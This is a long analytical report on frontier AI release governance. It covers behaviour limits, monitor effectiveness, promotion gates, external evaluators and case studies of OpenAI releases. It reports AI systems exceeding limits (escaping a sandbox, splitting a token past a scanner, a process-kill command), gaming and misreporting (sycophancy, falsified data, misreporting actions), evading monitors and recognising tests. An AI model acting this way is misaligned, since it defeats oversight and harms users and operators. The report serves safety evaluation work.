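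The EU's code of practice covers tendencies as well as abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the code and California's law, gives the clearest view of how this works in a company. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It separates the question of how large a risk is from whether the risk is acceptable. A tier for loss of control can't be based on ability alone, because a model that could escape control but never tries to is a different problem from one that tries often.

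OpenAI has since proposed limits that all developers would share. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a plan to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $q_t$ to the token that actually comes next at position $t$, its log-perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_t,$$

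and lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they could monitor models well enough.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is available during training, so it would make a good alert level. It can't establish that a model is safe because, as OpenAI itself points out, letting a model reason for longer raises its ability without lowering its perplexity. Developers also measure it on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. No other developer had agreed to the plan when The Vanguard USA reported it.

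### Deriving a behaviour limit

To set a behaviour limit, the company can work backwards from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose customers will run 10 million sessions a month, and the company decides that at most ten a month may involve a severe violation, such as the agent deleting a customer's records without permission. That implies a rate of

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

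Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent runs without a severe violation, by the rule of thumb from the alignment battery. An agent with exactly that rate would still exceed ten violations in about 42% of months, because ten is only the average. To stay within ten in 95% of months, the agent would have to average about 6.2 a month, and the company would need 4.9 million clean runs to show that.

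No small company can write 3 million different situations. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean runs would also produce 60,000 transcripts for people to read. If the agent recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, the company needs 15 million runs instead of 3 million. It therefore can't show before release that the agent alone is good enough for unrestricted use on this scale, so it has to reduce the amount it needs to show.

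Let $N$ be the number of sessions a month, $V$ the number of severe violations the company accepts, and $m$ the share of attempted violations that a monitor stops before they do damage. The highest acceptable rate of attempts and the number of clean runs needed to support it are

$$p_{\max} = \frac{V}{N(1-m)}, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p_{\max}}.$$

| Release, with $V = 10$ | Sessions a month | Share the monitor stops | Highest rate of attempts | Clean runs needed |
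|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no monitor | 10 million | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Everyone, monitored | 10 million | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Selected customers, no monitor | 100,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Selected customers, monitored | 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Only the bottom row is realistic for most companies. It depends on the monitor stopping 90% of attempts, so the company needs a lower bound on the share it stops. Stopping 29 out of 29 planted violations would be just enough, provided they are as hard to spot as real ones. An attempt doesn't count as stopped if the monitor raises the alarm after the records have gone.

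Restricting access reduces the total harm but not the risk to each customer who still has access. That risk is a hundred times higher with ten violations in 100,000 sessions than with ten in 10 million. The company should therefore choose early customers who know about the risk and keep backups, or accept fewer than ten violations while access is limited.

A limited release also produces evidence. Suppose that 100,000 sessions pass in a month without the monitor reporting a severe attempt, and that it would detect 90% of them. The upper bound on the rate is then

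$$\frac{3}{0.9 \times 100{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{30{,}000},$$

which would support about 3 million monitored sessions a month under the same limit. This holds only if the new customers' jobs resemble the old ones. A hospital might give the agent more sensitive passwords than a games studio does, so the company should widen access by type of customer as well as by number.

Grading violations by severity makes the limits easier to test. Opening an extra folder and deleting a database both exceed the agent's scope, but the company can tolerate the first far more often. If the company also knows that at most one violation in a hundred is severe, limiting all violations to one in 10,000 runs keeps severe ones to at most one in a million. Testing the limit on all violations takes about 30,000 runs with no violations.

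The one-in-a-hundred figure needs separate evidence, because a clean record can't support it. The company would need about 300 recorded violations, none of them severe. Stress tests could supply these, although violations under heavy pressure may be worse than ordinary ones. The share of violations that are severe may also rise with ability, since a more skilled agent can do more damage when it commits one. For the same reason, the company should count a failed attempt at severe damage as severe.

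### When inability can replace evidence of good conduct

The company can skip some of this testing if it can show that the agent couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. An agent without network access can't log in to a neighbouring machine, so the company doesn't need to measure how often it would. Google DeepMind made the most ambitious public argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It was a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

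*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the reasoning. Let $H$ mean that the model causes severe harm by scheming, $S$ that it is as stealthy as the best humans, and $A$ that it understands its own situation well enough. The argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

Severe harm would require both abilities, and the model lacks at least one. Google DeepMind used capability tests to support the second claim. The argument needs no evidence that the model is well behaved, which is a great advantage when a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

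*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions the claim that harm requires exceptional stealth. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone hiding anything, because in each case one change had passed ordinary checks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send over four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million.

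The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss is well above it. Neither case shows how often a model could get a deliberately harmful change past its reviewers, but both undermine Google DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The coding company should expect the same weakness in any inability argument of its own, because a test can show that the agent lacks a skill but not that the harm requires that skill. Showing that requires a careful study of the ways things go wrong.

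The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, specified which tools counted as part of the model, or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had little contact with the company, so it may have had answers it didn't publish. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or written it as research.

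The reviewers' most useful objection is that the safety case may not hold for long. According to the model card they examined, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert level, models built before the next regular tests will too. But customers want an agent that understands its surroundings, so developers are working to build that ability, and the safety case relies partly on its absence. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state what observations would invalidate it.

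The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework partly does this. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level in the table above when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. From then on, the company periodically reassesses the risk and may take into account the model's tendencies and its own defences. A developer that can no longer show a model is incapable of serious harm, and is still unsure the model would behave well, may also argue that its oversight would catch the model before it did such harm.

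Isolating a model during training supports another kind of inability argument, that the model has no opportunity to do harm. This argument also depends on the model lacking the skill to break out. The Hugging Face incident showed how such an argument fails. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests their isolation directly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. It has also introduced safety cases.

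At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that every developer show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), reports that the first threshold would require evidence that people can monitor the model well enough. Because a developer would need this evidence before the model existed, it couldn't rely on tests of the finished model. It would have to forecast the model's ability from smaller models and stop training if the forecast proved too low.

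For the coding agent, the company should write the expiry conditions into the argument. The claim that the agent can't break out of its test environment should lapse when the company trains a new version, adds a tool, gives the agent more time to work or improves the harness. It should also lapse when the upper bound on the relevant skill reaches the alert level, even if the agent has never tried to escape.

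## Writing promotion rules and assigning responsibility

Thresholds and behaviour limits change nothing until the company ties them to decisions. A promotion rule does this by stating which results a model must show before it moves to the next stage. The company should write its rules before it trains the model, because once a launch date is near, people find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

The coding agent passes through four stages.

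| Stage the model is entering | What the team must have finished | What a failure leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | A short capability battery, compared with the alert levels; a few hundred alignment runs; a check that the training environment is isolated | Ability at an alert level: run the full capability battery and tighten isolation. Rising misconduct: pause training and look for the cause |
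| Internal use | The full capability battery; the alignment battery with the tools and permissions staff will use; a test of the monitor with planted violations | Ability over a threshold: add security and monitoring first. Misconduct over a limit: no internal use, or use without network access and passwords |
| Limited release | The alignment battery on the customers' version, ending in a fresh confirmation run; the safeguard battery | Misconduct over a limit: retrain, or remove the permission that caused the trouble. Weak safeguards: fix them and test again |
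| General release | A review of every incident in the limited release; new tests of whatever has changed; a safeguard test of the final version | Stay at limited release, or withdraw the model if the failure is severe |

The capability battery runs early because its results determine how much evidence is needed from the other two. Most of the safeguard battery can't run until the filters and account rules exist.

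### Why internal use needs its own gate

An agent needs safety testing before a company's own staff start using it, not just before customers do. Staff are unlikely to misuse the agent, but its own conduct is the main danger inside the company. Staff tend to get the newest model first, and they connect it to source code, passwords and perhaps the systems that train its successor.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work unsupervised for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the contest rules called for a submission on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up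 at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and made the submission. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token to fetch other systems' private solutions, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

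The account is good evidence that internal use needs a gate, but weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI gives no counts, and it tested the safeguards on situations it already knew about. It also rated every action the safeguards missed as low-severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A grader who considered what the command would have done might well have called it severe.

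Internal use can also have effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

For the coding agent, the internal gate should include test jobs as long as the real ones, since ten-minute tasks are weak evidence about an agent that will work overnight. The company should start with a short list of users and make sure someone can pause a run at any hour. The same precautions should apply to capability tests with the safeguards off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking such a test, and OpenAI disclosed in August that models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries at two outside testing partners.

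### Why the results must stay separate

Many companies prefer to compare models by a single number. Suppose the coding company weights capability at 0.7 and good conduct (the percentage of runs without misconduct) at 0.3.

| | Capability | Good conduct | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 70 | 98 | 78.4 |
| Candidate | 80 | 90 | 83.0 |

The candidate wins, although its misconduct rate is 10%, compared with 2% for the current model. In 100,000 jobs like those in the test, that would mean 10,000 incidents instead of 2,000.

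The weights set a price at which capability can buy off misconduct. Each extra point of capability makes up for

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3$$

points of conduct, so with its ten-point lead the candidate would still win if it misbehaved in 25% of runs. Changing the weights only changes the price. If conduct counted for 56%, the current model would narrowly win, but a candidate with a capability score of 81 would beat it.

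A model can also raise its average by becoming more dangerous. If the capability score includes hacking tests, a candidate gains points for breaking into networks, even though that ability is a reason for stronger protection under the company's own thresholds.

The alternative is to apply each limit separately and then choose the most useful model among those that pass. If $U(m)$ is the usefulness of model $m$, $\bar r_k(m)$ the upper bound on its rate of behaviour $k$, and $L_k$ the limit for that behaviour, the company solves

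$$\max_m \; U(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar r_k(m) \le L_k \;\text{ for every } k.$$

With a limit of 5%, the candidate fails, and the company keeps the current model as long as that model's own upper bound is below 5%. A candidate must also pass the safeguard tests and have any protections that a capability threshold requires. The company should measure usefulness by how well the version customers get does legitimate jobs, not by the best-case scores from the capability battery.

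### Whether gates ignore a real trade-off

An engineer might object that caution and usefulness do trade off, since customers will stop using an agent that asks permission before opening every file. A fixed limit also gives strange results for agents close to it. An excellent agent with an upper bound of 0.51% fails, while a mediocre one with 0.49% passes.

When the company sets the limit, it trades usefulness against harm, since a looser limit allows a more useful agent and more harm. Setting the limit in advance keeps the people who want to launch a particular model from loosening it once they have seen that model's results. If a slightly looser limit would have let through a much better agent, the company can reconsider the limit for the next release. Mild faults, such as asking too many questions, need no limit because they make the agent less useful and so already lower $U$.

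Better engineering also removes some apparent trade-offs. OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember instructions, which kept it aligned for longer and should also make an agent more useful.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Separate gates don't protect the company from luck. Suppose the team saves 20 checkpoints during training, each with a true violation rate of 2%, and tests each one 200 times. A checkpoint should show about four violations. The chance that it shows at most one is

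$$0.98^{200} + 200 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{199} \approx 0.089.$$

If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is

$$1 - (1 - 0.089)^{20} \approx 0.85.$$

The team will probably find a checkpoint that seems to misbehave in 0.5% of runs or fewer, even though none is better than the others. Checkpoints from the same training run often fail in the same situations, which makes this somewhat less likely than if they failed independently.

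Selecting among checkpoints can also invalidate the upper bound. With no violations in 200 runs, the 95% upper bound is just under 1.5%. If the limit is 1.5%, a single checkpoint with a true rate of 2% has less than a 2% chance of passing. With 20 such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%.

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint and then test it again in situations that were not used to choose it. A stricter statistical bound on all 20 checkpoints would also work, but it would take about twice as many clean runs per checkpoint, or 4,000 more in total, while retesting only the chosen checkpoint takes 200 runs. The retest can also show whether the agent has learned to behave well only in situations like those it trained on, a problem that no correction to the old results can fix.

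The team should divide its situations into a set for training, a set for comparing checkpoints and a sealed set for confirmation. It should keep variants of the same situation in the same set, or the sealed set will contain near-copies of the training set. OpenAI reports that improving a model on tests built from its incidents led to safer behaviour in use, which is a good reason to train on incidents. After that training, the team needs different situations to confirm the result.

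Repeating a confirmation run on new checkpoints makes a false pass more likely. A checkpoint with a true violation rate of 2% has a 1.8% chance of getting through 200 runs without a violation, but if the team tries ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one gets through is about 16%. The rule should limit the number of tries and require the team to record every failed one.

The team will be less tempted to repeat a failed test if a good agent has a fair chance of passing the first time. For a limit of 0.1%, the smallest possible confirmation test is 3,000 runs with no violations. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.02%, one-fifth of the limit, would pass only about 55% of the time. If the team decides beforehand to use 6,300 runs and allow up to two violations, the standard of proof is the same, but that agent passes about 87% of the time.

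### Sample rules

The company still has to decide what happens when results are missing, when a version is worse than the last, or when someone wants an exception. These sample rules use invented figures.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A result is missing or invalid | It counts as a failure until the team has a valid result |
| A new version misbehaves more than an earlier one | If the difference is unlikely to be chance, the alignment lead must explain it in writing before promotion, even if the new rate is within the limit |
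| The model's weights change | Repeat all three batteries |
| The system prompt, a tool or a permission changes | Repeat the affected alignment and safeguard tests; repeat the capability tests if the change could strengthen a dangerous skill |
| A filter or access rule changes | Repeat the safeguard battery. An urgent fix that only adds restrictions can go live at once, with tests within a week |
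| Someone asks for a waiver | An executive outside the product team may grant it for up to 30 days, in writing, with the reason and the extra protection. Nobody may waive a limit on severe violations |
| Ability reaches an alert level | Add stress tests and longer jobs to the alignment battery |
| Ability crosses a threshold | Lower the behaviour limits in proportion to the harm the agent could now do, or give it less access |

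Without a rule on missing results, a team that expects a bad result could avoid it by letting time run out. The rule also covers cases where an evaluator can't reach a verdict, for instance because the agent's output repeatedly refers to being tested.

Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss a slow decline. If misconduct rises by 20% with every version, it goes from 0.10% to 0.43% after eight versions, and no single step is large enough to detect in a few thousand runs. The company should also compare each new version with the best-behaved one it has released.

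Urgent fixes need testing afterwards because a restriction can itself cause misconduct. If a new filter blocks the agent's usual way of finishing a job, the agent may look for a way around it.

When a release needs a waiver, the record should still show the failure and note that the company released the model under extra restrictions. If most releases need a waiver, either the limit is wrong or the company isn't following it.

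The last row extends the earlier formula for harm, $a \times q$ (the chance of an attempt times its chance of success). If each success does damage $D$, the expected damage per job is $aqD$. To keep it below a fixed level $H$, the company needs

$$a \le \frac{H}{qD}.$$

If a new version succeeds in 50% of attempts where the old one succeeded in 10%, the limit on attempts has to fall to a fifth of what it was. A company that relied on 3,000 clean runs now needs 15,000. Even that may not be enough if the new version is also better at recognising tests. When the testing becomes too expensive, the company can remove the permissions that make the damage possible.

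### Who runs the tests and who can stop a release

The people who train the agent know a lot about how it might go wrong, so they should help build the batteries. They should not see the sealed situations or run the tests that decide a promotion. A separate evaluation team should run those tests, with one person responsible for each battery.

Someone must also be responsible for reading transcripts and reporting what they find, so that an early warning like the agents' message board at OpenAI reaches the people in charge. The coding company should keep a single log of conduct findings and require whoever signs a promotion to read it.

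One named executive should sign each promotion and list the results that support it. The heads of evaluation, security and product should all have to agree before a release. If any of them blocks it, an executive with no stake in the launch date should review the objection within a few days and give a written decision, so that one person can't block a release forever. The engineer on duty should be able to pause a running agent without asking anyone, since a mistaken pause usually wastes a few hours of work, while a mistaken decision to continue could destroy a customer's records.

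A company with ten employees can't give each of these roles to a different person. It should at least make sure that the person who signs doesn't earn a bonus for launching on time, and it could pay an outsider to run the confirmation test.

Even in a well-run process, the company that profits from a release decides whether to go ahead with it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned release after the model did poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that no private company should make such decisions, because competitors have strong incentives to release anyway. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in June for mandatory outside tests and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models.

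### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have often worked on the developer's terms. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". According to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

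Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators look into narrow questions and need approval to publish.

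The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers advance faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. They still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

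Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

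OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
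- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, far more than most outside testers get, but critics say this is not the access OpenAI promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't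 look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the criticism about selected contacts agrees with Apollo's own description of its terms.

Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work as essential.

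The most important gap for promotion rules, which the blogger Zvi identifies in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An outsider could examine a model thoroughly and never learn that the company had skipped a gate. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would come closer to checking this, because it would cover how test results affect release decisions.

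The coding company can't host four research groups, but it can hire one outsider to attack the safeguards and another to compare the records of past promotions with the written rules. The contracts should fix the fee in advance and let both state publicly what they weren't allowed to see.

### Audit duties

Most of this is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices law. Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

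The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review risk assessments and protections when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The bill therefore implies that these developers will have something like an internal gate, but they decide what it contains.

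The bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has made specific senior people responsible and given them enough power. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with quarterly summaries for officers and directors. If officers and directors had read the summaries, such a channel would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

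California and New York have no such audit duty. New York's legislature passed one, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

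The Illinois audits check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with vague rules could pass easily. An auditor can hardly check a promise to release a model only when its conduct is "acceptable". If the rule instead allows at most two violations in 6,300 fresh runs, the auditor can ask for the logs and count the violations.

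## Testing the rules against actual release decisions

Four release decisions from 2025 and 2026 show where rules like these would have changed the outcome. They can't show how often release decisions go wrong, because three of the four come from OpenAI, the developers chose which results to report, and there is no public record when a company quietly drops a model or releases a faulty one that nobody complains about.

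### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing before the release.

The capability results for mathematics, coding and general usefulness looked good, as did the results of most behaviour tests. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom had spent time talking to the model and felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

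The safeguard tests couldn't cover this gap, because the ones that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. Misuse filters didn't help either, because the users were honest.

OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers' unease and released the update to everyone by 25 April. Two days later it saw that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On the Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could affect many people.

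Both a merged score and separate capability and alignment scores would have favoured releasing the GPT-4o update, because the results going into them were good. But the rule that treats a missing result as a failure would have held the update back until someone tested for sycophancy. That rule works only for behaviours already on the list. If nobody has thought to list a fault, a tester's unease may be the only warning, so the company should require the team to turn such concerns into a small test before launch. For GPT-4o, the team could have compared the old and new versions on a few hundred conversations in which the user was wrong.

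The user trial was also less independent than it looked, because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that the update had added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial whether or not it helped them. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it added that several changes had looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

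OpenAI then promised to let hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It set no numerical limits, so it would still have to decide for each launch how much evidence was enough to block it.

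### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI's capability tests had put GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" cyber level. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer.

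OpenAI ran the benchmark with the access it gives approved defenders, which suits a capability test. The follow-up with newer flaws makes it unlikely that memorisation explains the finding.

The alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were also much better than its predecessor's.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
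| Looked for a way past a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a high-severity flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. It designed most of the others as stress tests.

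The bottom row comes closest to a rate for real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks in which its staff had used Codex, its coding agent, and had each model write a new final turn, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. To check the realism, OpenAI had another model try to distinguish the original runs from the simulated ones. It picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

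Astra received 34 flags for high-severity misconduct and Sol received 73, a difference too large to put down to chance. Despite this improvement, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, which an average across behaviours would have hidden.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the behaviour limits worked out for the coding company. Astra's rate was

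$$\frac{34}{54{,}218} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}600},$$

with a 95% upper bound of about one in 1,200. Of the four releases in the earlier table, only the most restricted, to selected customers with a monitor that stops 90% of violations, would allow a rate that high. OpenAI released Astra much more widely. That doesn't make the release reckless, because the company's limits were invented and some of the flags may have been false alarms. Some real violations were also less serious than deleting a customer's records. In one, Astra read a service's secret token without permission while looking into duplicate notifications.

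The outside evidence was less reassuring. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version and found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way. In Codex simulations, Astra showed such awareness in its reasoning in only 9.6% of runs. It still did better than Sol even without the tasks where either model showed awareness, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

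OpenAI added several safeguards for Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used filters to screen requests and applied stricter refusals to accounts that looked risky. It monitored every run in which Astra used tools, including runs by its own staff. However, the monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, where Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to. The alignment tests and the monitor are meant to compensate for each other's failures, but both become less reliable if a model gets better at recognising oversight.

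OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these protections. It then offered the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. On 3 September it began releasing the rest of the model to selected customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that other paying customers, except those on the cheapest plan, would get access next.

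A merged score could have led to opposite decisions, depending on how it counted hacking skill. If the skill earned points, Astra would have ranked as the best model available and been an obvious candidate for full release. If it lost points, the company might have withheld a model that had become better behaved and that defenders could use. The separate results supported restricting the cyber functions and releasing the rest, an option that neither merged score would have revealed.

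### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Its capability results were better than earlier models', with gains in writing and in finishing difficult tasks without help, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Its alignment results were worse than its predecessor's in two areas. The model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

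OpenAI has not said whether it tested extra safeguards that might have made the model acceptable. It had a monitoring system for GPT-6 Astra and could presumably have used it again. Its decision to withhold the model is consistent with its statement in the earlier system card that monitoring can't replace good alignment. The decision also fits the promise that followed the GPT-4o update, since deception helped to block this launch.

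Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade off" between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The coding company's paired tests check for both laziness and exceeding scope. A team that measured only whether the agent finished its jobs would have seen the improvement, but not whether the agent had exceeded its scope.

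The trade-off is probably not fixed, since GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than Sol and more likely to respect restrictions. But Jain's remark is a good reason to retest scope and honesty whenever a developer trains a model to be more persistent.

OpenAI announced the decision without publishing the figures outsiders would need to judge it. It didn't say how often the model misreported its actions or exceeded its authority, how large the decline was, or what limits the model had missed, and it gave no capability scores. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez notes that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined the terms it used for these faults. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, supports the decision but adds that the released information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

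The missing figures also make it impossible to calculate a merged score. Depending on the weights, the capability gains and the reduction in laziness might have outweighed the decline in honesty.

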